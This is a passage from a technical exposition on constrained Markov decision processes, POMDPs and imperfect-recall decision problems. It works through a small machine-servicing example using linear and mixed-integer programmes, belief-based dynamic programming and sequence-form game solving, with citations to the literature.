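Ties between actions cause a milder problem. Suppose servicing at stage 0 paid 7 instead of 4. Running and servicing a good machine would then both be worth 17, and every mixture of the two would be optimal. The simplex method moves between corners of the feasible set, so it would return one action or the other. Interior-point methods move through the interior and typically return a mixture. An unexpectedly random policy in a problem without side constraints therefore usually indicates ties. In such a problem, one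 can pick any action with positive frequency in each state. The resulting policy is still optimal, because all of these actions have zero slack and it only reaches states that the old policy reached. Many solvers also offer a "crossover" step that moves to a corner. With side constraints, picking one action is not safe, because the policy may satisfy them only with the mixture.

### Why corner solutions are deterministic

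A corner of the feasible set is a point that does not lie midway between two other feasible points. A linear programme over a bounded set always has an optimal corner. At a corner, the number of positive variables cannot exceed the number of equations they appear in, since otherwise one could shift these variables slightly in two opposite directions and still satisfy every equation.

Suppose a corner solution reaches $n$ state-stage pairs. The flow constraint of an unreached pair contains no positive frequencies, because a positive frequency leading there would mean the pair was reached. That leaves the $n$ constraints of the reached pairs, so at most $n$ frequencies are positive. Each reached pair needs at least one positive frequency, so each has exactly one, and the policy is deterministic at every pair it reaches.

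Adding $K$ linear constraints adds $K$ equations, with a slack variable for each inequality. Up to $n + K$ frequencies can then be positive. Choosing one action per pair requires $n of them, and the remaining $K$ allow randomisation in at most $K$ pairs. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same count to show that at most one state needs a random choice in a problem about long-run risk. For finite-horizon problems, *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) derives the corresponding limit from a theorem in Altman's 1999 book.

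### Capping the probability of a bad machine

A Markov decision process with limits on expected costs or frequencies is a constrained Markov decision process. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) notes that a constrained problem, unlike an ordinary one, may have no deterministic optimal policy. The machine shows why. Suppose the owner must keep the probability of a bad machine at stage 1 to at most 0.25:

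$$x_1(\text{bad},\text{run}) + x_1(\text{bad},\text{service}) \le 0.25.$$

If the owner runs the good machine at stage 0 with probability $p$, the machine is bad at stage 1 with probability $0.5p$, and the expected reward is $17p + 14(1-p) = 14 + 3p$. The cap requires $p \le 0.5$, so the best policy runs or services the machine at stage 0 with probability 0.5 each and has an expected reward of 15.5. At stage 1 the owner runs a good machine and services a bad one, as before. The optimal frequencies are 0.5 for each action at stage 0, then 0.75 for running a good machine and 0.25 for servicing a bad one. There are four positive frequencies for three reached stage-state pairs, so the policy randomizes at one pair.

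Raising the cap by 0.01 allows $p$ to rise by 0.02, which adds 0.06 to the reward. The reward therefore increases at a rate of 6 per unit of probability added to the cap. This rate holds for caps up to 0.5. Above that, the owner always runs the machine, so raising the cap further doesn't increase the reward.

As the permitted probability of a bad machine rises from 0 to 0.5, the best reward rises in a straight line from 14 to 17, and the slope of that line is the constraint's shadow price. The two ends of the line correspond to deterministic policies that differ in one action. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves a general version for long-run average costs, assuming that no policy splits the process into separate long-run regimes. Under that assumption, the best trade-offs form a surface made of flat pieces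 whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, and the policies at neighbouring corners of the set of occupancy measures differ in a single state.

### Backward induction with a penalty

Plain backward induction selects running because its value of 17 exceeds the 14 for servicing, but running breaks the cap. Ruling out running altogether would satisfy the cap but reduce the reward to 14. The owner also cannot impose the cap at stage 1, because by then the machine is already either good or bad. In larger problems, the risk allowed in one state depends on the risk incurred in the others, but backward induction treats each state separately.

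The cap's dual variable solves most of this problem. In the value programme, the cap becomes a variable $\lambda \ge 0$, which adds $0.25\lambda$ to the objective and subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward for each bad machine at stage 1. For a fixed $\lambda$, the rest is an ordinary Markov decision process that backward induction can solve. A bad machine at stage 1 is worth $4 - \lambda$, so running the good machine at stage 0 is worth $17 - 0.5\lambda$, while servicing it is worth 14.

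| Penalty $\lambda$ | Worth of running | Worth of servicing | Best action | Probability of bad machine | Reward before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 14 | run | 0.5 | 17 |
| 4 | 15 | 14 | run | 0.5 | 17 |
| 6 | 14 | 14 | either | 0 to 0.5 | 14 to 17 |
| 8 | 13 | 14 | service | 0 | 14 |

At $\lambda = 6$ the two actions tie, and the value programme's objective is $14 + 6 \cdot 0.25 = 15.5$. Every mixture of the two actions is therefore optimal under the penalty, including the right one. To find the right one, the owner has to return to the cap and solve $0.5p = 0.25$. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives the corresponding conditions for long-run averages. A policy is optimal if it solves the Bellman equation with the penalised reward, satisfies the constraints, and uses the full allowance of every constraint whose multiplier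 is positive.

Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call the belief that solving the penalised problem is enough the "scalarization fallacy". In one of their experiments, an algorithm adjusted the policy and the price together, and a simulated walker trained to keep below a certain height swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. The machine's owner would have the same trouble if the price rose whenever the cap was broken and fell whenever there was room to spare, because the best response would keep switching between always running and always servicing. Standard methods guarantee only that the average over the training run approaches the optimum, and averaging a neural network's parameters does not average its behaviour. ReLOAD changes the updates by extrapolating from the last two gradients, and under suitable conditions its final policy provably converges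 as well.

The search for the price can start from an upper bound. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) derives one from any policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The price is at most the constrained optimum minus that policy's reward, divided by the spare room. Always servicing the machine earns 14 and leaves 0.25 of the cap unused, so the price is at most $(15.5 - 14)/0.25 = 6$, which is its exact value in this example. Before knowing the constrained optimum, the owner can use the unconstrained optimum of 17 instead, which gives a bound of $(17 - 14)/0.25 = 12$, and search between 0 and 12.

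*Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, 2015) projects the unconstrained deterministic policy onto a convex set of feasible policies. The resulting randomised policy has a guaranteed minimum reward but is not necessarily optimal.

### When the plan no longer looks best

In an ordinary Markov decision process, an optimal plan remains optimal for someone who reconsiders it halfway through. This can fail when an expected value is capped. Chong and colleagues discuss an example by Haviv from 1996, in which a process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. It has a 50% chance of entering a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state with a choice between an income of 10 per stage and an income of 20 per stage with 10% of the time in bad states. Someone starting in that state would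 take the 20. But for someone planning from the beginning, taking the 20 would bring the expected time in bad states to $0.5 \cdot 20\% + 0.5 \cdot 10\% = 15\%$, which exceeds the cap, so the only feasible plan is to take the 10.

Chong and colleagues show that the plan is still optimal for a modified problem in which the cap at the later state is 5%, because the other branch has used up the rest. Haviv objected to the form of the constraint itself, asking why a branch that did not happen should restrict the decision now.

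*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the opposite problem, where a plan takes too much risk. A rover chooses between two tunnels and must keep its expected wheel damage to at most 5. Rocky ground causes 10 units of damage. The more rewarding tunnel is rocky with probability 0.5, and the rover gets a signal that is right 80% of the time. After a warning, the expected damage in that tunnel is 8, but the optimal policy still sends the rover in, because the low expected damage after a reassuring signal brings the average from the start down to 5. If the rover replanned after the warning, it would choose the other tunnel. The paper proposes requiring expected total damage to stay within the limit after every history, which also guarantees a deterministic optimal policy.

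A different remedy keeps the original constraint but adds the remaining allowance to the state. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) proves that dynamic programming then works, with decisions that also determine how the allowance changes from stage to stage. The resulting plan is optimal from every later combination of state and allowance. However, each constraint adds a continuous variable to the state.

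### Extreme points in more general models

The machine's owner could toss the coin before the start instead of at stage 0, and then follow one of two deterministic policies. With $K$ constraints, a random choice among $K+1$ deterministic policies is enough. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) credits Feinberg and Rothblum with showing that, for processes that eventually end, these policies can be chosen and ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state.

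The weights of such a mixture can differ from the action probabilities. Suppose two policies for a long-run problem differ in one state, which the first visits 40% of the time and the second 20%. An equal mixture of their occupancy measures gives the first policy's action in that state a frequency of 0.2 and the second's 0.1, so the recovered policy takes the first action with probability 2/3. Luo and Pappas's mixing formula is the recovery rule applied to the mixture.

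Recent work extends these results to infinitely many states, where counting equations no longer works. Piunovskiy and Zhang study processes that end under some policies but never end under others. They prove that the extreme points of the set of finite occupancy measures are exactly the finite occupancy measures of deterministic policies that do not change over time. Under further conditions, including nonnegative costs, a problem with $K$ constraints has an optimal mixture of $K+1$ such policies. But not every optimal policy is a mixture of this kind. In one of their examples, a policy leaves a state according to a coin toss at every stage, so the average stay is two stages. The deterministic policies leave after one stage or never, so the average stay under any mixture of them is either one stage or infinite.

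Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, consider processes whose expected duration is finite under every policy, with a uniform bound on how slowly the process can end. They show that, for any policy and any $d$ reward functions, some mixture of $d+1$ deterministic policies has the same $d$ expected total rewards.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, show that deterministic policies suffice if no single state ever has positive probability, as when the state includes an exact temperature. If the machine's owner could also read an irrelevant temperature with a continuous distribution, they could satisfy the cap without tossing a coin by running the machine only when the reading was above its median.

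### Changing the starting distribution

Backward induction gives a policy that is optimal from every start, but the best policy under a cap depends on the starting distribution. Suppose the machine starts bad with probability 0.2. The owner services a bad machine, which is then good at stage 1 and doesn't count towards the cap. The owner can therefore run a good machine with probability 0.625 instead of 0.5, and the expected reward is again 15.5. Keeping the old probability of 0.5 would earn 15.2. The reverse mistake is worse because it breaks the cap. If the machine always starts good and the owner runs it with probability 0.625, it is bad at stage 1 with probability 0.3125.

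Tercan and Ozay give three upper bounds on the best reward from a new starting distribution that don't require solving the problem again for that distribution. The simplest reuses the old values and penalty. The starting distribution appears only in the objective of the value programme, so the old solution remains feasible and its objective is still an upper bound. For the machine, both values at stage 0 are 14 under the penalty of 6, if we take the lowest feasible value for the unreached bad state. The bound is therefore $14 + 1.5 = 15.5$ for every starting distribution. It is exact when the machine starts bad with probability at most 0.5. If the machine always starts bad, the true optimum is 14, because the cap no longer binds.

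The second bound measures how far the solution of a linear programme can move when its constraints change slightly, and the third relies on the optimal reward being a concave function of the starting distribution. In the numerical comparison, the bound from the old values and price was the tightest. The second was up to two orders of magnitude looser, but it also gives a lower bound on the optimal reward. The third was the loosest and requires solving one constrained problem for each possible starting state and another for the uniform distribution.

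## Hidden states: linear programmes over histories

So far, the machine's owner could see at every stage whether the machine was good or bad. Suppose at stage 1 the owner sees only a warning light, which shows "ok" or "alarm" and is right 80% of the time in either condition. As before, the machine starts good, and the rewards are 10 for running a good machine, 2 for running a bad one and 4 for servicing. The best expected total drops from 17 to 16.2. A linear programme can still find this maximum, but its variables have to refer to what the owner has done and seen, because the owner cannot act on anything else.

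### Why the state-based programme overestimates the reward

The occupancy programme over states contains no signals, so hiding the state does not change its solution. At stage 1, the recovered policy still runs a good machine and services a bad one, which the owner cannot do without knowing the machine's condition.

The value of 17 is still an upper bound, because the frequencies of any policy that relies on the light also satisfy the flow constraints. But some solutions no longer correspond to any policy the owner could follow. Cohen and Parmentier (2018), in *Linear programming for Decision Processes with Partial Information*, attribute this to a missing condition. In their setting, decisions depend only on the current observation, so the action must be independent of the state given that observation.

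Averaging the solution over the hidden states does not fix it. After running the machine at stage 0, the owner could run it again with probability 0.8 after "ok" and 0.2 after "alarm", matching the probability that the machine is good. This earns 15.72 in total, less than the 16 from ignoring the light and always running.

### Histories in place of states

The remedy is to have one frequency $x_t(h,a)$ for each history $h$ and action $a$. The history-based programme needs two sets of numbers, and both come from beliefs. Let $b_h(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ given history $h$, and let $q(z \mid s')$ be the probability of signal $z$ in state $s'$. If the decision maker takes action $a$ and then sees $z$, the new history is $haz$, and Bayes' rule gives

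$$\Pr(z \mid h,a) = \sum_{s'} q(z \mid s') \sum_s p_t(s' \mid s,a)\, b_h(s), \qquad b_{haz}(s') = \frac{q(z \mid s') \sum_s p_t(s' \mid s,a)\, b_h(s)}{\Pr(z \mid h,a)}.$$

The expected reward of action $a$ after history $h$ is $r_t(h,a) = \sum_s b_h(s)\, r_t(s,a)$. After the owner runs the machine, it is equally likely to be good or bad, so each signal has probability 0.5. "Ok" raises the belief in a good machine to 0.8, and running it then has an expected reward of $0.8 \cdot 10 + 0.2 \cdot 2 = 8.4$. "Alarm" lowers the belief to 0.2, and running it then has an expected reward of 3.6, less than the 4 from servicing.

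The history-based occupancy programme is

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{t,h,a} x_t(h,a)\, r_t(h,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x_0(\varnothing,a) = 1, \qquad \sum_{a'} x_{t+1}(haz,a') = \Pr(z \mid h,a)\, x_t(h,a) \quad \text{for all } t < T-1 \text{ and all } h, a, z,$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty history. Each flow constraint has a single term on the right, because only one earlier history and action can lead to $haz$. The programme is linear because the expected rewards and signal probabilities are fixed numbers. The history already records the decision maker's own actions, so the belief does not depend on how likely the policy was to take them.

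For the machine, the constraints are

$$\begin{aligned}
x_0(\text{run}) + x_0(\text{service}) &= 1,\\
x_1(\text{run, ok; run}) + x_1(\text{run, ok; service}) &= 0.5\,x_0(\text{run}),\\
x_1(\text{run, alarm; run}) + x_1(\text{run, alarm; service}) &= 0.5\,x_0(\text{run}),\\
x_1(\text{service, ok; run}) + x_1(\text{service, ok; service}) &= 0.8\,x_0(\text{service}),\\
x_1(\text{service, alarm; run}) + x_1(\text{service, alarm; service}) &= 0.2\,x_0(\text{service}).
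\end{aligned}$$

The best solution runs the machine at stage 0, then runs it again after "ok" and services it after "alarm", each with frequency 0.5. It earns $10 + 0.5 \cdot 8.4 + 0.5 \cdot 4 = 16.2$. The dual programme, which has one value per history, confirms that this is optimal. Its stage-1 values are 8.4 after running and seeing "ok", 4 after running and seeing "alarm", and 10 after servicing. The initial value must therefore be at least 16.2 to satisfy the constraint for running and at least $4 + 10 = 14$ to satisfy the one for servicing.

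The recovery rule is the same as before, with histories in place of states: $\pi_t(a \mid h) = x_t(h,a) / \sum_{a'} x_t(h,a')$. The two histories that begin with servicing have zero frequency, so the programme does not determine which action to take there.

The light is worth only 0.2 to the owner because it is barely reliable enough to change a decision. If it is right with probability $q$, running after an alarm yields $10 - 8q$, which is less than 4 only when $q$ exceeds 0.75. The best total is then $13 + 4q$, which rises to 17 for a perfect light. When $q$ is between 0.5 (a pure guess) and 0.75, the owner gains nothing by using the light.

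Limits on hidden events remain linear, because a history's belief converts its frequency into frequencies of states. The best plan runs a bad machine at stage 1 with probability $0.5 \cdot 0.2 = 0.1$. Halving this to 0.05 adds the constraint

$$0.2\,x_1(\text{run, ok; run}) + 0.8\,x_1(\text{run, alarm; run}) \le 0.05,$$

and the best total falls to 15.1.

Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, write the same problem with realisation weights, which leave out the signal probabilities. The weights of the actions after a signal add up to the weight of the sequence before it, and the signal probabilities move into the objective. The coefficient of each full-length sequence is the probability of its signals times the sum of its expected rewards. "Run, ok, run" contributes $0.5 \cdot 18.4 = 9.2$ and "run,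 alarm, service" contributes $0.5 \cdot 14 = 7$, again 16.2 in total. The POMDP objective printed in the paper omits these coefficients and adds up only the weights. That sum is 2 for every policy in the machine example, so anyone implementing the programme has to put the coefficients back.

### Dynamic programming over beliefs

The alternative is to work backwards, as for visible states. Since the decision maker needs only the current belief, a POMDP is a fully observed Markov decision process whose states are beliefs, a standard result that *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) recounts. Its Bellman equation, in the finite-horizon form of Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, is

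$$V_t(b) = \max_a \Big\{ \sum_s b(s)\, r_t(s,a) + \sum_z \Pr(z \mid b,a)\, V_{t+1}(b^{az}) \Big\},$$

where $b^{az}$ is the belief after action $a$ and signal $z$.

There are infinitely many beliefs, so a program cannot store a value for each. But for a finite horizon, a finite number of linear functions describes the values at all beliefs. At stage 1, if the machine is good with probability $\beta$, running pays $10\beta + 2(1-\beta)$ and servicing pays 4. The value is the larger of the two. The supporting vectors, (10, 2) for running and (4, 4) for servicing, represent these functions by listing the rewards for a good and a bad machine. The lines cross at $\beta = 0.25$, so the owner should run the machine above that belief and service it below.

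To build the vectors for an earlier stage, choose an action $a$ and, for each signal $z$, a vector $\alpha_z$ from the next stage. Together they form a plan, whose reward from each hidden state is

$$\alpha(s) = r_t(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_t(s' \mid s,a) \sum_z q(z \mid s')\, \alpha_z(s').$$

With two first actions and two choices after each of two signals, the machine has eight such plans.

| First action | After "ok" | After "alarm" | Reward from good | Reward from bad |
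|---|---|---|---|---|
| run | run | run | 16 | 4 |
| run | run | service | 16.2 | 5.6 |
| run | service | run | 13.8 | 4.4 |
| run | service | service | 14 | 6 |
| service | run | run | 14 | 14 |
| service | run | service | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| service | service | run | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| service | service | service | 8 | 8 |

Only (16.2, 5.6) and (14, 14) can be best, and they give the same expected value when the owner's belief that the machine is good is about 0.79. At stage 0, an owner who is 90% sure that the machine is good should run it and expects 15.14, while one who is 70% sure should service it and expects 14. The owner would have to solve the history programme again for each of these starting beliefs.

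In this table, every other vector is no better than one of the two survivors in either state, so discarding it is easy. Sometimes a vector loses only to a combination. Suppose the owner could also patch the machine at stage 1, for a reward of 6 if it is good and 3 if it is bad. Patching beats running on a bad machine and beats servicing on a good one, yet it is never the best choice. A small linear programme detects this by looking for the belief at which a vector $\alpha$ has the largest advantage $\delta$ over all the others:

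$$\max_{b,\,\delta} \; \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s b(s)\,[\alpha(s) - \alpha'(s)] \ge \delta \;\text{ for every other } \alpha', \quad \sum_s b(s) = 1, \quad b \ge 0.$$

If the optimum is zero or negative, the vector can be discarded. Patching compares best with running and servicing at a belief of 0.25, but even there it yields 0.25 less than either. The dual solution gives a mixture that beats patching in both states. Running with probability 3/8 and servicing with probability 5/8 yields 6.25 on a good machine and 3.25 on a bad one, each 0.25 more than patching.

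*The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) describes the same build-and-prune procedure for cooperating agents. Here each vector needs an entry for every combination of a hidden state and the other agents' plans.

Pruning matters because $n$ vectors at one stage produce $|A|\,n^{|Z|}$ candidates at the stage before, where $|Z|$ is the number of signals. With the two vectors left after pruning, the owner has eight candidates at a third stage, instead of the 128 that all eight vectors would produce. Point-based methods, which also exist for games, go further and update vectors only at selected beliefs.

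### Merging histories with equal beliefs

The history programme can use the same idea. If the owner services the machine at stage 0, it is certainly good afterwards, so "service, ok" and "service, alarm" lead to the same belief. Nothing that happens later depends on which of them occurred, so one pair of variables can replace two. In general, if $x_t(b,a)$ is the frequency of taking action $a$ with belief $b$, the flow constraints become

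$$\sum_{a'} x_{t+1}(b',a') = \sum_{b,a,z:\; b^{az} = b'} \Pr(z \mid b,a)\, x_t(b,a).$$

This is an ordinary occupancy programme whose states are the reachable beliefs, so the proof of the recovery rule carries over.

How much merging saves depends on the problem. In the example with an object in one of two rooms, ten readings from an 85% reliable sensor can form 1,024 sequences. If the object stays put, the belief depends only on how many readings were "left", so there are eleven possible beliefs. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) uses a problem with the same sensor accuracy, in which agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door again, so earlier readings become irrelevant. In problems with less symmetry, two histories rarely give exactly the same belief. Even when they should,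 rounding can make the computed beliefs differ in the last digits, so a program has to compare them with a small tolerance.

A common approximation keeps a fixed grid of beliefs. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) reduces the POMDP to a Markov decision process over grid points and solves a linear programme whose variables are the frequencies of grid points and actions. A belief between grid points can be treated as a weighted average of its neighbours. Because the value is a maximum of linear functions, this averaging can overestimate but never underestimate it. For the machine, a grid of 0, 0.5 and 1 raises the value after an alarm from 4 to $0.6 \cdot 4 + 0.4 \cdot 6 = 4.8$ and the total to 16.6. Replacing 0.5 with 0.25, where the two vectors cross, gives the exact total of 16.2.

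One can also write a linear programme over the continuum of beliefs. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre treat general state spaces of this kind and approximate the infinite programme by finite ones. They combine the constraints into finitely many groups, relax the equations to inequalities and limit the number of variables. The optimal values converge under suitable conditions, but approximating the policies in a way that converges requires further work. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) says that linear programming is difficult to scale for POMDPs because the beliefs form a continuum.

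### Growth and computational complexity

Without merging, the number of histories is multiplied by $|A||Z|$ at every stage. According to *An Investigation*, the number of sequences ending in an action, and hence the number of variables, is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |A|^t |Z|^{t-1} = |A|\, \frac{(|A||Z|)^T - 1}{|A||Z| - 1}.$$

The machine has two states, two actions and two signals. If its state stays hidden at every later stage, the programmes grow as follows.

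| Horizon | Variables over states | Variables over histories | Flow constraints over histories | Deterministic plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 42 | 21 | 128 |
| 5 | 20 | 682 | 341 | about 2 billion |
| 10 | 40 | 699,050 | 349,525 | about $10^{308}$ |

The number of plans grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, because a plan needs an action for every sequence of signals, and the number of sequences itself grows exponentially. Replacing plans with histories removes one of the two exponentials. Aras and colleagues also point out that each constraint contains at most $|A| + 1$ variables however long the horizon, and this sparsity helps solvers considerably.

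The remaining exponential growth reflects the difficulty of the problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that solving finite-horizon POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, as van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) note in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. It includes all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A method that ran in time polynomial in the model's size and the horizon would therefore solve every problem in both classes in polynomial time. Linear programmes are solvable in polynomial time, but the history programme is itself exponentially larger than the model. The number of supporting vectors can also grow exponentially with the horizon. For discounted problems without a last stage, Cohen and Parmentier cite a proof that the problem is undecidable,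 so no algorithm can solve every case exactly.

### Limited memory breaks linearity

An obvious way to avoid the growth is to let the policy use less information. Suppose a night-shift worker operates the machine at stage 1 and sees the light, but does not know whether the owner ran or serviced the machine earlier. The worker must act in the same way after "run, alarm" and "service, alarm". The ratios that define the two action probabilities must be equal, so

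$$\frac{x_1(\text{run, alarm; run})}{0.5\,x_0(\text{run})} = \frac{x_1(\text{service, alarm; run})}{0.2\,x_0(\text{service})},$$

and multiplying out the denominators gives

$$0.2\,x_1(\text{run, alarm; run})\,x_0(\text{service}) = 0.5\,x_1(\text{service, alarm; run})\,x_0(\text{run}).$$

Both sides are products of variables, so this is not a linear constraint.

No rewriting of the equation in the same variables can make it linear, because the set of feasible frequencies is no longer convex. One policy is to run the machine at stage 0 and, at stage 1, to run it only after "ok". Another is to service it first and then always run it. The worker can carry out either policy. But the midpoint of their frequencies would require the worker, after an alarm, to service the machine if the owner ran it at stage 0 and to run it if the owner serviced it, and the worker cannot tell which the owner did.

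Forgetting does not lower the best total if the owner always runs the machine at stage 0, because the worker then knows what happened. Under the previous section's cap of 0.25 on the probability of a bad machine, the owner runs the machine at stage 0 with probability 0.5, and forgetting lowers the best total from 15.1 to 15. The worker achieves 15 by ignoring the light and always running the machine. After an alarm, the machine is now good with probability 3/7, compared with 1/5 if the owner had certainly run it. This probability depends on the policy, so the expected rewards are no longer fixed coefficients.

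A log entry saying "ran" or "serviced" would restore the lost 0.1. For any fixed $n$, *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) turns a controller with $n$ memory values into a memoryless policy, whose action depends only on the current signal, on a POMDP with $n$ times as many states and signals. Finding such a deterministic controller is NP-complete. The choice of what to remember also matters. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* gives an example in which a summary updated at every stage is optimal, but storing the latest observations in the same amount of memory is not.

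### Mixed-integer programmes and relaxations

For memoryless policies, Cohen and Parmentier return to frequencies of states but split them by signal. If $x_t(s,z,a)$ is the probability of state $s$, signal $z$ and action $a$ occurring together, and $x_t(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, then

$$x_t(s,z,a) = \pi_t(a \mid z)\, q(z \mid s)\, x_t(s).$$

The number of variables grows only linearly with the horizon, but the equation multiplies an action probability by a frequency. This product is manageable because, for a finite horizon, some deterministic policy is always optimal among memoryless policies, as *Integer programming for weakly coupled stochastic dynamic programs with partial information* (2020) also notes. The decision maker sees one signal per stage, so the earlier argument against needing to randomise can be applied to each signal in turn, with all other decisions held fixed.

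With $\pi_t(a \mid z)$ equal to 0 or 1, three linear inequalities, known as McCormick inequalities, can replace the product:

$$x_t(s,z,a) \le q(z \mid s)\,x_t(s), \qquad x_t(s,z,a) \le \pi_t(a \mid z), \qquad x_t(s,z,a) \ge q(z \mid s)\,x_t(s) + \pi_t(a \mid z) - 1.$$

If the action probability is 0, the second inequality forces the frequency to 0. If it is 1, the first and third force the frequency to equal $q(z \mid s)\,x_t(s)$. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers typically use branch and bound, which solves linear programmes without the whole-number requirement and splits the problem when one of these variables comes out fractional.

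Dropping the requirement gives a quick upper bound. Cohen and Parmentier (2018) prove that this relaxation is at least the best value with full memory, but explain that as a bound it is no better than the value with the state visible. In the machine example, the relaxation can set every stage-1 action probability to 0.5, which leaves the inequalities loose enough to allow running every good machine and servicing every bad one, for a total of 17. The paper tightens the bound by adding variables that also record the previous state and action. Given these and the current signal, the action must be independent of the current state. This is roughly like letting the decision maker learn each state one stage late. Since the machine's initial state is already known, the tightened bound is exactly 16.2.

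A memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history. But on 60% of the benchmark problems in the 2022 paper, the best memoryless policy was within 20% of the optimum. The paper also uses memoryless policies to plan ahead: at each stage the decision maker computes the current belief from the full history, chooses an action as if all later decisions would be memoryless, and replans after the next signal.

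Mixed-integer programmes still require a lot of computation. On random problems with 20 states and five stages, van Zuijlen and Antunes found them impractical beyond three signals and three actions. Their own method improves a deterministic memoryless policy one stage at a time, sweeping forwards and backwards. With the other stages fixed, the best actions for one stage are easy to compute from the probabilities of the states at that stage, which depend on earlier decisions, and the rewards still to come, which depend on later ones. On a problem with 500 states, 100 signals, 100 actions and 50 stages, the method stopped after 15 seconds. The policy it finds is only guaranteed to be locally optimal, meaning that no change at a single stage would improve it.

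Similar products arise when two cooperating agents each remember only their own history. The probability of a joint history then contains the product of the agents' realisation weights, so the objective is bilinear, meaning linear in each agent's weights separately. Aras and colleagues restrict the weights to 0 and 1 and give each joint sequence its own variable, which again makes the problem a mixed-integer programme. Their method solved a two-agent version of the tiger problem over four stages in 72 seconds, while the only other exact algorithm then able to solve it took hours.

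### Forgetting as polynomial optimisation

In game theory, a decision maker who forgets has imperfect recall. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that sequence-form algorithms then stop working, even with a single player. The problem becomes one of maximising a polynomial in the action probabilities. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, recount that, conversely, maximising any polynomial over such probabilities can be written as a decision problem with forgetting. Deciding whether a given reward is attainable is therefore NP-complete, even if an error of a fixed size is allowed.

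Local search can miss the best policy. Anderson and Montúfar (2026), in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs*, study memoryless policies that do not change over time in problems without a last stage. They show that polynomial inequalities bound the set of achievable values, and that the reward can have isolated local maxima. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, the commercial solver Gurobi, which searches for a global optimum, finished only on tiny problems. Regret matching, a method from game solving, favours actions that would have done better in the past. Across 61 test problems, it reached locally optimal policies faster than gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude.

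Stronger relaxations can certify a global optimum. Consider a driver who may pass the same junction twice and cannot tell the two visits apart. In an example from Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, turning left with probability $x$ each time gives an expected payoff of $x^2 + 4x(1-x)$. Always turning left pays 1 and never doing so pays 0, but $x = 2/3$ pays 4/3. Randomising helps here because one decision rule applies twice in the same run. The identity

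$$\frac{4}{3} - \big[x^2 + 4x(1-x)\big] = 3\left(x - \frac{2}{3}\right)^2$$

proves that no policy does better, because a square is never negative.

Zheng and colleagues search for such certificates automatically. For a given maximum degree, a semidefinite programme finds the smallest bound that sums of squares can prove. Semidefinite programmes generalise linear programmes by requiring a matrix of variables to have no negative eigenvalues. Higher degrees give tighter bounds. If the decision maker never faces the same decision twice without noticing, the bound is exact at a finite level that depends on the number of distinguishable decision points. But the matrix grows quickly, and with 20 action probabilities it already has 53,130 rows at level 5.

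## Solving a zero-sum game in one linear programme

The history programme for a single decision maker is linear because its signal probabilities and expected rewards are fixed numbers. In a game, both can depend on the opponent's unknown policy. The sequence-form programme solves this problem by using separate variables for each player, and its solution contains an optimal policy for each.

A small coin game illustrates the method. Player 1 secretly picks heads or tails. Player 2 sees a signal of the pick that is right 75% of the time, then also picks heads or tails. Player 1 wins 2 from player 2 if both pick heads, wins 1 if both pick tails, and loses 1 if the picks differ. As a zero-sum POSG, the game has two stages, with player 1 acting at stage 0 and player 2 at stage 1, while the other player has only a dummy action.

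### Why joint frequencies do not work

Let $x_H$ and $x_T$ be player 1's probabilities of picking heads and tails. Let $y_{hT}$ be player 2's probability of answering a heads signal with tails, and define $y_{hH}$, $y_{tH}$ and $y_{tT}$ similarly. The probability that player 1 picks heads, the signal says heads and player 2 answers tails is $0.75\, x_H\, y_{hT}$. In every zero-sum POSG, the joint frequency of two histories and the actions that follow them is likewise the product of the probability contributed by chance, player 1's realisation weight and player 2's realisation weight.

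These joint frequencies do not form a convex set. Suppose that both players always pick heads, or that both always pick tails. Each pair of policies is possible. At the midpoint of their joint frequencies, player 1 picks heads half the time and player 2 matches every pick, which player 2 cannot do with a signal that is wrong a quarter of the time. To exclude such points, one would have to require that player 2 answers a heads signal in the same way whatever player 1 picked. If $f$ denotes the joint frequencies of pick, signal and answer, this requirement is

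$$f(H,h,H)\, f(T,h,T) = f(H,h,T)\, f(T,h,H),$$

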